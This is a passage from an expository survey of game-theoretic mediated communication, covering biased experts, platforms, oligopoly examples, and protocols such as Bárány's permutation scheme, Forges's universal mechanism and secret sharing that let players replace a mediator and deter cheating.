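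The limit follows from a short calculation. Let $L$ denote the decision maker's average squared error and $\ell(\theta)$ the expected loss of an expert whose number is $\theta$. The decision maker always picks the average of the numbers that fit what she has heard, so her errors average zero, and the average of $\ell(\theta)$ over all numbers is $L+b^2$.

Honesty provides another expression for the same average. If no expert gains by imitating one with a slightly different number, then $\ell$ must change with $\theta$ at the rate $-2(\bar a(\theta)-\theta-b)$, where $\bar a(\theta)$ is the average action he gets. Adding up these changes, starting from $\theta=0$, gives an average loss of $\ell(0)+b-2L$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

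$$L=\frac{b(1-b)+\ell(0)}{3}.$$

A loss can't be negative, so $L$ is smallest when $\ell(0)$ is zero. A plan is therefore as good as any mediator's if the expert with the lowest number always gets $b$, the action he wants.

The same formula gives the cost of having only one round of talk. With $j$ intervals, the expert at 0 gets the midpoint of the lowest interval, which differs from $b$ by $1/(2j)-jb$. Squaring this and dividing by three gives the shortfall that Jain and Roy report:

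$$\frac{(2j^2b-1)^2}{12j^2}.$$

The shortfall is zero when $b$ is exactly 1/2, 1/8, 1/18 or any other value of the form $1/(2j^2)$. Between these values, talk falls short:

| Bias | Intervals in one round | Average squared error, one round | Average squared error, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
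| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

The loss is largest at a bias of 1/4, where a single round of direct talk first becomes useless but a mediator still removes a quarter of the error. The loss is negligible for small biases, and there is none at 1/2 and above, where a mediator can't convey anything either.

### When more rounds are enough

The three-stage conversation in the previous section, which used a bias of 0.1, had an average squared error of 0.03, exactly the same as with the mediator. An expert with the lowest number got an action of 0.1.

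The same kind of conversation works for every bias $b$ up to 1/8. The expert first says whether his number is below $2b$, and if it is, she picks $b$. Otherwise they hold a jointly controlled lottery to decide how finely he may describe the remaining range. An expert whose number is exactly $2b$ wants her to pick $3b$, so he would lose $4b^2$ by saying "below". If he says "above" and the lottery doesn't let him say more, she picks the midpoint of the remaining range. When $b$ is at most 1/8, this midpoint is at least $2b$ higher than he wants, so he loses at least $4b^2$. He loses less than $4b^2$ if he may describe the range finely enough, so the lottery's odds can be set to make him indifferent between "below" and "above".

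With a larger bias, the risk of having to stop no longer deters the expert from saying "above". If the bias is 0.2, an expert at 0.4 wants 0.6. Saying "below" gets him 0.2, while saying "above" and then nothing more gets him 0.7, so he says "above". Some other conversation might still work. But Arieli and colleagues credit the 2009 paper with an example in which a mediator makes both sides better off than talk of any length could. Since three stages are enough for biases up to 1/8, any such example in this model must involve a bias above 1/8.

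A decision maker without a mediator may be able to change the bias instead. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong, and neither side knows future demand. Headquarters can commission a public study of demand. The study can't lower the bias on average, but it can make the expected bias lower after one report and higher after another.

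When the expected bias is 0.08, one round of talk leaves an average squared error of 0.0263, compared with 0.0245 with a mediator. If demand is uncertain enough, a study can have two possible results, one that moves the expected bias to 1/18 and another that moves it to 1/8. One round of talk matches the mediator at both values, and the average squared error falls to 0.0242. This is slightly better than using a mediator without the study, because each additional unit of bias adds less error than the one before.

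### A test for when a mediator helps

Outside this model, Arieli and colleagues give a partial answer. They show that a mediator can't help either side when the receiver has only two actions, but can help both when she has three. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) gives a more general test for games in which the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does and not directly on what the sender knows, as with a seller who only wants to make sales.

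Corrao and Dai illustrate the test with a product that suits either general users or specialists. The potential buyers are two general users and one specialist. The product is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to anyone else, and it costs 1/3, so people buy if they think it has at least a 1/3 chance of suiting them. Suppose the probability that it suits specialists is 1/6. With no further information, only the two general users buy. If that probability were between 1/3 and 2/3, all three would buy, and if it were higher, only the specialist would.

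When the seller talks directly to the buyers, every message he uses must lead to the same number of sales, or he would only send the one that sells the most. He can't always sell three, because the buyers' beliefs have to average 1/6, so he sells two. Corrao and Dai note that more rounds of talk don't increase the maximum payoff a sender of this kind can get.

A platform can raise his average to 2.25 by sending the buyers one of three messages, with these probabilities:

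| Seller's report | "General users" | "Either" | "Specialists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suits general users** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Suits specialists** | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Everyone buys after "either", because the probability that the product suits specialists is then exactly 1/3. Only one person buys after "specialists". A seller whose product suits general users would like to get "either" more often, but he would have to report "specialists" and risk selling only one. He averages 2.25 whichever report he makes, so he gains nothing by lying.

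In general, honesty requires zero covariance between the sender's payoff and the receiver's belief. If his payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought the product suited specialists, he would always report "specialists". Direct talk has to satisfy the stricter condition that his payoff never varies.

To apply Corrao and Dai's test, we start from the receiver's initial belief and move it in one direction. A mediator helps if we first reach a belief that gives the sender more than talk does, and then, further along, one that gives him less. With finitely many actions, this test is exact for almost all initial beliefs. In the example, the seller makes three sales at a probability of 1/3 and one sale at a probability of 1. If the initial probability were above 2/3, he would make only one sale by talking, and the platform couldn't help him because no message could make him sell less.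 A mediator also can't help if the sender's payoff rises as the receiver becomes more confident of something, since the covariance would then be positive.

If the platform could check the product for itself, the seller could average 2.5. Corrao and Dai prove that whenever verification would give the sender more than direct talk does, it would also give him more than a mediator who relies on unverified reports does.

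### Rivals with private costs

When both sides have private information and both act, a mediator can also reward honesty with information. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) studies two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. In their example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of either 0 or 2. Suppose each firm can make at most 0.9 units and has a low cost with probability 0.8.

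A low-cost firm always produces 0.9. A high-cost firm wants to produce 1/3 if its rival also has a high cost, but only 0.05 if its rival has a low cost. Both firms would gain if they could commit in advance to reveal their costs. But if they announce their costs without such a commitment, a high-cost firm earns 0.024 on average by telling the truth and 0.047 by claiming a low cost, because the claim leads a high-cost rival to cut its output from 1/3 to 0.05.

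A mediator can stop this by collecting the reports in private and making an announcement only when both firms report a high cost. A high-cost firm that lies still deters a high-cost rival, but it now has to choose its output without knowing the rival's cost, and earns only 0.018. A low-cost firm produces 0.9 in any case, so it has no use for the information and no reason to claim a high cost. The firms then produce exactly what they would if each knew the other's cost.

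Goltsman and Pavlov prove that no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can influence output in a broad class of such markets. They assume that every type of firm always produces something, that the firms' costs are independent, and that a firm's price falls in a straight line as its rival's output rises. They leave open what happens when the conversation has no fixed limit on rounds.

If some firms have costs so high that they never produce, talk can be informative, because those firms don't mind admitting that their costs are high. Goltsman and Pavlov also find that when there are enough firms, they can carry out the mediator's scheme themselves.

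### When even a mediator learns nothing

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies games with any number of similar players, in which each wants to choose a higher action when the others do. In the main example, firms set prices for products that are partial substitutes.

Suppose each firm privately knows its own cost. A high-cost firm charges more, so if reports have any effect, its rivals must on average charge more when it reports a high cost. Low-cost firms have the strongest reason to claim a high cost, because they make more profit on each customer they win from rivals and so gain most when rivals charge more. The mediator can't fix this by giving firms that report a low cost better information about their rivals' prices. In this model the information is worth the same to every type, so a reward large enough to keep low-cost firms honest would also lead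 high-cost firms, which care less about rivals' prices, to claim a low cost. Whatever the distribution of costs, the only plans in which every firm is honest are those in which reports have no effect.

In Goltsman and Pavlov's market, a low-cost firm produces more, so it gains more when its rival cuts output. Reporting a low cost makes the rival do this, so the incentives to tell the truth and to follow the plan are aligned. Dai and Merotto find that this can also happen with price competition if firms have private information about demand instead of costs. A firm with strong demand charges more and also gains more when its rivals raise their prices.

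The mediator can then ask each firm whether its demand is above a cutoff. When all the firms report low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals on average but sometimes learns what they are doing, while a firm that reports high demand faces higher prices and learns nothing. The plan works only if a firm with the lowest possible demand will give up the higher prices for the information, which requires that lowest demand to be far enough below average.

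Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 4, and each sells a quantity equal to its private demand level, minus half its own price, plus a quarter of its rival's price. If the lowest possible demand level is 2, a mediator can help only if the average demand level is above 6. With no production costs, the average would have to be above 10, because higher profit margins make firms keener to push up each other's prices.

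Simultaneous public announcements convey nothing here as long as firms never price below cost. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, and what it learns from their announcements doesn't depend on what it announces itself. A mediator can make what a firm learns depend on what it reports.

In Dai and Merotto's model, no type of player is worse off in a communication equilibrium than without communication. But the players' total payoff is below what a mediator could achieve by observing their types directly, unless having no information was already best. If the private information is product quality, which raises both demand and costs, in some cases firms would gain by agreeing in advance to share it, but no mediator could get them to report it honestly once they knew it.

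### Threats of conflict and the cost of honesty

Talk can also fail when every type wants the same response. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that can each attack or hold back. Some groups always attack, while normal ones prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will hold back. Even a normal group that plans to attack does better if the other side holds back, so any group would send whichever message sounded most reassuring. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov state that free messages convey nothing in their basic model, but that messages convey some information if sending them has even a tiny cost that differs between types.

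Talk can still be useful when agents want the same response. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a 2004 model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which free talk can make an arms race very unlikely if countries that would arm in any case are rare. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that the underlying game in that model has several equilibria, so different messages can lead the players to different ones. Their own market model has only one possible equilibrium once the firms finish talking.

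Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, studies how much welfare a group can lose because its mediator needs honest reports. The paper considers games such as commuters choosing routes or volunteers choosing tasks, where each extra person adds less when others have made the same choice. In the version relevant here, each player's payoff equals what they add to total welfare. A mediator who knew everyone's type could always achieve the highest possible welfare in these games, but Fujii constructs a game with independent types in which no communication equilibrium achieves more than 4/5 of it. With independent types and no communication, the best equilibrium always achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the maximum, or about 63%, and in the worst cases no more than that.

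## How several players compute a plan that none of them sees

In a group of three or more players, some can exchange messages that others never hear, which is impossible with only two. The group can use this secrecy to replace the mediator. The players can draw a plan by lottery, tell each player only her own part, and take everyone's type into account without revealing it. The methods below work if everyone follows the rules. The next section discusses why self-interested players would do so.

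### Drawing a plan and hiding it

Gerardi illustrates the basic method with three players. They want to pick one of three joint plans, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 3 goes left under plans A and B and right under plan C. She has to learn which way to go but nothing else about the plan, and the other two have to learn nothing about it.

The method uses permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. One of the six permutations of the letters A, B and C, for example, replaces A with C, B with A and C with B. Player 1 privately draws two permutations at random, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$, and player 2 privately draws a letter $x$. The plan is $\sigma(x)$, the letter that $\sigma$ puts in place of $x$. Neither player knows the plan, because player 1 doesn't know $x$ and player 2 doesn't know $\sigma$.

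Suppose player 2 draws B and player 1 draws the permutations in the first two rows of this table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$\sigma$** | C | A | B |
| **$\alpha$** | C | B | A |
| **$\alpha\sigma$ (first $\sigma$, then $\alpha$)** | A | C | B |
| **Player 3's table** | right | left | left |

The plan is $\sigma(\text{B})$ = A, so player 3 should go left. She finds this out in four steps:

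1. Player 1 sends player 2 the combined permutation $\alpha\sigma$.
2. Player 2 looks up his letter, B, in $\alpha\sigma$ and finds C. He sends C to player 3.
3. Player 1 sends player 3 the table in the last row, which undoes $\alpha$ and shows only her action. The entry under A is "right", because $\alpha$ turns plan C into the letter A and she goes right under plan C.
4. Player 3 looks up C in her table and finds "left".

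Player 1 receives no messages, so for him $x$ could still be any letter and the three plans remain equally likely. Player 2 knows B and $\alpha\sigma$ but can't infer anything about $\sigma$ from them. For each of the six permutations that $\sigma$ might be, exactly one $\alpha$ produces the $\alpha\sigma$ he received, so all six permutations remain equally likely, and so do the three plans.

Player 3 knows the letter C and her table. From the table she can tell that $\alpha$ turned plan C into the letter A, but not which of plans A and B it turned into the letter C. She therefore thinks plans A and B are equally likely, just as she would if a mediator had told her to go left. If player 1 had sent her $\alpha$ itself, she would have known the plan.

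As in a jointly controlled lottery, the three plans are equally likely if either player 1 picks $\sigma$ at random or player 2 picks the letter $x$ at random, whatever the other player picks.

### Bárány's scheme for four players

To replace the mediator completely, the players need a scheme that gives every player an action, not just player 3. The mathematician Imre Bárány published one in 1992 in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*. He proved that four or more players can do without a mediator who only recommends actions, which he calls "Fortune".

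The problem resembles dealing cards without a dealer, which Bárány and Zoltán Füredi had studied earlier in *Mental poker*. There, too, each player must learn her own hand and nothing about the other hands or the rest of the deck.

The players start with a list of plans in which every entry is equally likely to be chosen, so more likely plans appear more times. In Chicken, for example, the best mix of plans for the two drivers together has both swerve half the time, only the first go straight a quarter of the time, and only the second go straight a quarter of the time. The list therefore has four entries, and "both swerve" appears twice.

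Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, set out a version of Bárány's scheme. It begins with six secrets, one for each pair of players. In each pair, one player draws the secret at random and sends it to the other. In the notation of the three-player example, they are:

| Secret | Players who know it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **$x$, an entry in the list** | 2 and 4 | The plan is $\sigma(x)$ |
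| **$\sigma$, a permutation** | 1 and 3 | The plan is $\sigma(x)$ |
| **$\alpha_1$, a permutation** | 3 and 4 | Hides the plan from player 1 |
| **$\alpha_2$, a permutation** | 1 and 4 | Hides the plan from player 2 |
| **$\alpha_3$, a permutation** | 1 and 2 | Hides the plan from player 3 |
| **$\alpha_4$, a permutation** | 2 and 3 | Hides the plan from player 4 |

Nobody knows both $\sigma$ and $x$, so nobody knows the plan $\sigma(x)$. Each player $i$ needs to learn the disguised plan $\alpha_i\sigma(x)$, then receive a table that undoes $\alpha_i$ and shows only player $i$'s action.

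Player 2 already knows $x$, so she needs $\alpha_2\sigma$. After the initial draws, each message has to come from two players, so that the receiver can compare the two versions and notice any cheating. Only player 1 knows both $\alpha_2$ and $\sigma$, so the players send the combination in two pieces, using an extra permutation $\tau_2$ that everyone except player 2 knows. Players 1 and 4 send her $\alpha_2\tau_2$, and players 1 and 3 send her $\tau_2^{-1}\sigma$, where $\tau_2^{-1}$ undoes $\tau_2$. When she combines the pieces, $\tau_2$ cancels out and leaves $\alpha_2\sigma$, but she can't work out $\sigma$ from either piece. Players 1 and 4 then send her the table that undoes $\alpha_2$.

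Player 1 knows $\sigma$ but not $x$. Players 2 and 4 send him $\tau_1(x)$, which is $x$ disguised by a permutation he doesn't know. Players 2 and 3 send him $\alpha_1\sigma\tau_1^{-1}$, which removes the disguise and applies $\sigma$ and $\alpha_1$ in a single step, so he sees only the result, $\alpha_1\sigma(x)$. Player 2 can help send this second message because she has already learned $\alpha_1\sigma$, in the same way that she learned $\alpha_2\sigma$. Players 3 and 4 learn their actions by the methods used for players 1 and 2, respectively. Laclau and colleagues add another layer of permutations so that the players can announce the final tables publicly.

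Gerardi wanted every message to come from three players instead of two. Five players then can't split the plan into $\sigma$ and $x$, because if three know $\sigma$ and three know $x$, at least one knows both. His five-player scheme instead builds the plan from three permutations and a list entry. At least three players know each of these four secrets, but every player is missing one of them.

### Sharing a secret

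These schemes replace the mediator when there are no types to report. When the plan depends on types, the players must also feed in their private information without revealing it. Computer scientists call this problem secure multiparty computation. As Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) describe it in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, each agent has a private input and must learn the value of some function of everyone's inputs while learning nothing else about the others' inputs. With a mediator this is easy, since the agents send it their inputs and it sends back the results.

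Without a mediator, the agents can use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that anyone with enough pieces can recover the value and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it. Suppose four firms want to add firm 1's cost, which is 3, to firm 2's cost, which is 5. They do all their arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

Firm 1 hides its cost on a line. It draws a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends each firm $z$ the value of $3+4z$, keeping the value for $z=1$ itself. Firm 2 draws a slope of 2 and does the same with $5+2z$. Each firm then adds its two shares:

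| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the cost 3** | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **Share of the cost 5** | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum of the shares** | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

The sums lie on the line $8+6z$, because adding two lines adds both their slopes and their starting values. The starting value, 8, is the total cost, and any two firms can recover it from their sums. For example, Firms 1 and 2 hold 3 and 9, so the line rises by 6 at each step. One step back from 3 is −3, which equals 8 modulo 11.

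A single share reveals nothing about the cost. Firm 3's share of firm 1's cost is 4, but a line through that point can start at any value from 0 to 10, and for each starting value exactly one slope fits. Since all slopes were equally likely, firm 3 still considers every cost as likely as it did before. The firms use remainders because no method can make every slope equally likely with ordinary numbers, so a very large share would suggest a large slope or a large cost.

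If the firms announce the total, firm 1 can subtract its own cost of 3 and work out that firm 2's cost is 5, just as it could if a mediator announced the total. Secret sharing hides the inputs only during the computation, so the firms should reveal a result only to those whom the mediator would have told. *Secrecy without one-way functions* (2013) gives other ways for three or more parties to compute sums and products over private channels without encryption.

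### From sums to any plan

Many plans require multiplication. In Goltsman and Pavlov's market from the previous section, the mediator made an announcement only when both firms reported a high cost. If each firm enters 1 for a high cost and 0 for a low one, the product is 1 only when both costs are high, so it matches what the mediator would announce.

To multiply 3 by 5, the four firms can start by each multiplying their own two shares. They get 7 × 7 = 49, 0 × 9 = 0, 4 × 0 = 0 and 8 × 2 = 16, which modulo 11 are 5, 0, 0 and 5. These values lie on the curve $4+4z+8z^2$, which equals 4 at $z=0$. This is the correct answer because 15 is 4 modulo 11. But recovering it takes three firms instead of two, and each further multiplication would raise that number until it exceeded four.

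In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed how players can turn the result back into shares of the simpler kind without revealing it. A later, simpler version of their step uses a formula that holds for any such curve. Its value at 0 is three times its value at 1, minus three times its value at 2, plus its value at 3. Here this gives 3 × 5 − 3 × 0 + 0 = 15, or 4 modulo 11.

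Firms 1, 2 and 3 can therefore treat their products as new secrets and share each one along a fresh random line. If they draw slopes of 1, 3 and 2, the three lines are $5+z$, $3z$ and $2z$. Each firm then takes three times its share of the first line, subtracts three times its share of the second, and adds its share of the third. The results are 0, 7, 3 and 10, which lie on the line $4+7z$. The firms now hold ordinary shares of the product and can add or multiply them again.

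With finitely many types, the players can compute any plan using only addition and multiplication. For each combination of types, they can write a formula that equals 1 for that combination and 0 for every other. They multiply each formula by the plan's output for that combination and add the results.

Secret sharing can also do the mediator's other two jobs. For the lottery, every player secret-shares a random number. The players add these numbers without revealing the total, and the total decides the result. For private delivery, the players compute each player's recommended action in shares and send those shares only to that player, so nobody else sees enough shares to work out the action.

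Abraham and colleagues note that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol can replace a mediator exactly in games with four or more players, if players deviate only one at a time, even though its designers didn't consider what the players want. Unlike cryptographic methods, the protocol doesn't rely on any computation being too hard to carry out.

### Forges's universal mechanism

Game theorists reached a similar result by a different method. In *Universal Mechanisms*, Forges (1990) constructed a conversation scheme that can replace any mediator in games with at least four players. Its main idea is to draw the lottery in advance for every possible combination of types, and then have the players look up the right entry in code.

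The adviser game, with types a and b and actions x, y and z, shows how it works. Suppose two bystanders with no stake in the outcome join the adviser and the decision maker. Before the adviser says anything about his type, the four players prepare three things:

- **A code for the adviser.** He will say "red" if he is one type and "blue" if he is the other, and only he knows which colour means which type.
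- **A book with an entry for each colour.** For each type, a lottery has already picked an action with the mediator's probabilities. The book gives that action as a number from 1 to 6. The adviser and the bystanders each have a copy, but the decision maker does not.
- **A key for the decision maker.** It tells her which action each number stands for. Every action has two numbers.

Suppose "blue" means type b, the lottery has picked x for type a and y for type b, and the book has 5 for "red" and 1 for "blue". An adviser of type b publicly says "blue". He and the bystanders look up "blue" in the book and each send the decision maker the number 1. She uses her key to decode 1 as y.

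The decision maker has learned only what the mediator would have told her. She can't interpret "blue" without the adviser's code, so when she reads y she assigns probability 2/3 to type b, as she did when the mediator recommended y. The bystanders don't learn the type, and neither they nor the adviser learn the recommendation. They can't tell whether the two entries stand for the same action, because the numbers always differ. Saying the wrong colour has the same effect as lying to the mediator, so the adviser gains nothing by it.

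When several players have types, each announces a type in their own private code, and the book has an entry for every combination of announcements. When several players act, each has a separate book and key. In Gerardi's account, three other players hold a copy of each book and send its owner the number listed for the combination announced.

The code, the book and the key don't depend on anyone's actual type, so the players only need to draw them by lottery and deliver the results privately, which Bárány's scheme can do. In the adviser game, the lottery has nine equally likely results, three for each type, because all the mediator's probabilities are thirds. The colours can have two meanings, and there are 720 ways to assign the numbers, so the players draw one of 9 × 2 × 720 = 12,960 equally likely packages. Every permutation they send each other is a list of 12,960 entries. Computers could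 easily handle lists this long, but people are unlikely to exchange them.

Forges calls the mechanism universal because the rules of the conversation are the same whatever the game and whatever outcome the players want. The players need only finitely many different messages.

Forges had the players do part of their talking before they learned their types. This is a restriction because firms, for example, usually know their own costs by the time they talk to each other. Gerardi showed that players can do all their talking after learning their types, in games with four or more players whose payoffs and type probabilities are rational numbers. If everyone follows the rules, the timing makes no difference, since nothing in the early talk depends on a type. It matters only for players who might cheat, because a player who already knows her type knows more about what she could gain by cheating.

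Abraham and colleagues point out that the 1988 protocol predates the published papers by Bárány and Forges and is stronger, because it withstands groups of deviating players. But the economists did not derive their work from it. Bárány's discussion paper dates from 1987, and *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* lists a version of Forges's paper from the same year.

### Probabilities that are not fractions

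The permutation schemes need a finite list of equally likely entries, because the random permutations used as disguises make every entry equally likely. A list of four entries can give a plan a probability of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and longer lists can give any other fraction. But no finite list can give a plan an irrational probability such as $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.707), so the early theorems covered only plans with rational probabilities.

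If the payoffs and the probabilities of the types are rational, the players can reach the highest payoff that a mediator could give any one of them without using irrational probabilities. Maximising one player's payoff over the set of communication equilibria is a linear programme, so there is always a best solution at a corner of the set. Each corner is rational because it solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients.

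The players can also reach the equilibria between the corners. Gerardi has two players hold a jointly controlled lottery in which they announce any numbers between 0 and 1 instead of whole numbers. Players can use this lottery to select among several rational equilibria with any probabilities, and they then carry out the selected one. Everyone knows which equilibrium was selected, but nobody has a reason to disobey because it is itself an equilibrium.

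If the payoffs are irrational, some equilibria may not be mixtures of equilibria with rational probabilities. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme for these cases that needs at least five players. It also splits the desired lottery into rational ones. For example, a lottery that picks one plan with probability 0.707 and another with probability 0.293 is a mixture of a 3/4–1/4 lottery, used about 91% of the time, and a 1/4–3/4 lottery, used the other 9%. But here the players never learn which lottery they are using, so the separate lotteries don't have to be equilibria.

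To keep this secret, Wang divides the work between two groups. Players 1, 2 and 3 cut the range from 0 to 1 into labelled intervals and assign a rational lottery to each. They also make a numbered list for drawing a plan from these lotteries, and encode all the recommended actions. Players 4 and 5 receive the labels, the lengths of the intervals and the coded actions, but not their meaning. Everyone then helps draw a random point between 0 and 1 and a random entry in the list, which only players 4 and 5 see. They look up the coded actions and send them to the players concerned, who already have the keys. If players have types, they report these in code as well.

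Wang claims that the scheme takes a finite number of rounds, but that number has no fixed limit because the players draw again whenever they hit a dummy entry. The list contains these entries to make it harder to decipher. In Wang's example, two of the eight entries are dummies, so on average a quarter of draws have to be repeated.

Wang also argues that using infinitely many permutations would be impractical because real players couldn't write them down or send them. The same objection applies to the random point, which players have to send each other as numbers with infinitely many digits. They could instead draw the point one digit at a time and stop once they knew which interval it was in. This would usually take only a few rounds, but again there would be no fixed limit on the number.

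## Keeping players to the protocol

The protocols of the previous section work if everyone follows them, but a single false message can often mislead somebody. In Gerardi's three-player scheme, player 2 sent the letter C to player 3, who decoded it as "left". If he had sent A, she would have decoded it as "right" without noticing anything wrong. A protocol for self-interested players has to make such lies harmless or unprofitable. If there are enough players, the honest ones can correct a lie. Otherwise, they may know only that somebody has lied, and they have to rely on punishment.

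### Correcting a false share

The four firms in the secret-sharing example held the shares 3, 9, 4 and 10 of their total cost. These lie on the line $8+6z$ (keeping only remainders after division by 11), so the total is 8. Suppose firm 3 announces 7 instead of 4. The other three shares still lie on the line. No other line passes through three of the four points, because it would have two points in common with the first line and so be the same line. The firms can see that firm 3's share is wrong and replace it with 4.

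If only the first three firms take part, they see the shares 3, 9 and 7. No line passes through all three points, so somebody has lied, but it could be any of them:

| If the liar is | The true share is | The total is |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Firm 2** | 5 | 1 |
| **Firm 3** | 4 | 8 |

Firm 3 knows its own true share, so it can work out that the total is 8, while the other two firms cannot. With four firms, it would have gained nothing by lying.

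A firm can also cheat earlier, by handing out shares that don't lie on a line or by multiplying its shares incorrectly. Errors in multiplication are harder to trace because the correct products lie on a curve, and four points are enough to reveal one error on such a curve but not to locate it. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol includes further checks for these cases, so it needs no punishment and works whatever the players' payoffs are. Abraham and colleagues prove that no three-player protocol can work for all payoffs, so the designer of one has to know the players' payoffs.

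### Checking the record and punishing the cheat

In Bárány's permutation scheme, two players send each message, so the receiver notices if one of them lies. As Gerardi describes it, the receiver then stops the conversation and reports the discrepancy. The players find out who lied by examining the past messages, which requires a record that everyone can verify. In the game that follows, the others choose actions that keep the liar's payoff as low as they can. They do the same to a receiver who reports a discrepancy that never occurred.

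These threats are enough for a Nash equilibrium, but Gerardi relays two objections from the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath. One is that nobody may be willing to carry out the punishment. For example, three firms might be able to wipe out a fourth firm's profit by flooding the market, but they would lose money themselves.

The other objection is that a player who receives two conflicting messages might do better to guess which is true and carry on than to report the conflict. She may be the only one who knows that something is wrong, and if she reports it, she loses the plan and faces the punishment, which may hurt her as well. Forges's universal mechanism has the same two problems, because her proof relies on Bárány's scheme.

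### Following the majority

Gerardi's own protocol works without punishing liars. Three players send each message to a fourth, who accepts the version that most of them send. A single liar can't change what the receiver learns, so he has nothing to gain and the receiver has nothing to report. The players can also talk instead of writing, because nobody has to check past messages.

The method needs at least five players. With only four, three senders and a receiver, every player would know every message and could work out the whole plan. Even with five, the protocol sometimes has to create a third sender. For example, player 2 needs a combination of permutations that only players 3 and 4 can work out. Players 1, 3 and 4 send player 5 the part she is missing, disguised by a permutation she doesn't know. She can then work out the combination and join players 3 and 4 in sending it.

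For a sequential equilibrium, Gerardi also has to specify what the receiver believes when the messages conflict. If two senders agree, she believes them. If all three disagree, she believes the sender designated in advance in the protocol. These beliefs are consistent if we suppose that players make occasional mistakes, that two mistakes at once are much rarer than one, and that the designated sender makes fewer mistakes than the others.

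Gerardi proved that five or more players can reproduce every communication equilibrium in a sequential equilibrium if the game has full support and its payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers. This includes equilibria that give some player less than she would get in any equilibrium without communication. Threatening to return to an equilibrium without communication wouldn't deter her from deviating, because she would be better off there, but the result doesn't depend on such a threat.

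The theorem is useful to a decision maker who consults at least four experts and can decide how they talk, but can't commit to acting on what they say. She can find her best communication equilibrium with a linear programme, as if she had a mediator. Gerardi's protocol then lets her and the experts reach it by talking.

The protocol requires some announcements that several players hear at once. Āzacis and Vida (2025), in *A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists*, replace them with private messages in groups of four or more players. The sender privately tells three players, who then tell each other what they heard. Each then has three versions of the message and takes the majority for each binary digit. If the sender tells two of them 0 and the third 1, all three have two 0s and a 1, so they agree on 0. If the sender tells all three 0 and one of them passes it on as 1, the other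 two still have a majority of 0s.

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this exchange of messages in 1982. Āzacis and Vida add a set of consistent beliefs to it. Whatever a player has sent or received, she can believe that everyone else has settled on the same message as she has. Three players can't replace public announcements in this way.

### Two proofs for four players

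Bárány and Forges needed only four players for Nash equilibrium, and for about twenty years it was unclear whether sequential equilibrium required a fifth.

Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, showed that four players are enough to replace the mediator in a sequential equilibrium. They started from a protocol that was already a Nash equilibrium and added what they call *paranoid* beliefs. A player who receives an improper message believes that the others have misbehaved only towards her and are still honest with each other.

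Suppose one of four firms receives messages that make no sense. It believes that the other three have sent each other correct messages. Since the protocol can withstand one cheat, the firm expects the others to complete it and play their parts whatever the firm does, so it has no reason to disrupt the protocol. This argument avoids most of Gerardi's long case-by-case analysis and covers every plan that is a sequential equilibrium with a mediator, but it doesn't suit every task. Āzacis and Vida point out that paranoid beliefs fail in their replacement for public announcements, because a sender who had told the other players different things would expect them not to reach agreement.

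Laclau and colleagues kept Bárány's permutations but addressed the problem that a player who notices a lie may not want to report it. In their protocol, all the players discover a lie at the same time. Only player 1 sends the message to player 3, whereas in Bárány's protocol players 1 and 2 both send it. Player 2 instead draws a random permutation and sends it to players 1 and 3. At the end of the conversation, all three scramble the message with this permutation and announce the result simultaneously and publicly. If player 1 sent a false message, player 3's announcement will differ from player 2's. Player 4 hears the announcements but can't decode them, since she doesn't know the permutation.

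The players run eleven versions of the protocol side by side, with separate random draws for each:

- **One main version**, which works as above.
- **Six versions, one for each pair of players**, in which the two members of the pair never talk to each other directly. The other two players pass on each of their messages in two pieces, neither of which means anything alone.
- **Four versions, one for each player**, in which that player sends no messages at all.

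If the announcements reveal no lie in the main version, the players act on its result. Otherwise, they use the first of the six pair versions that shows no lie. If all seven contain a lie, the players talk for one more round, in which they report every message they sent or received in those versions and the liar confesses. They then use the version in which the liar said nothing, because he can't have tampered with it.

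A liar loses nothing by confessing, since every version gives the same distribution of actions. If he refuses to confess, the others can still identify him by comparing their reports. Honest players never disagree about which messages passed between them. The liar can't limit his disagreements to one other player, because one of the seven versions contains a lie even though he and that player never talk directly in it, so he is the only player who disagrees with at least two others. If nobody disagrees, the players treat all the reports as honest and use them to see who broke the rules. If an innocent player falsely confesses alongside the real liar, the other two players can work out from their own records which confessor lied first.

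Laclau and colleagues write out the proof for games without types and for an equilibrium concept somewhat weaker than sequential equilibrium. They state that it extends to sequential equilibrium and to games with types.

### A punishment that needs no culprit

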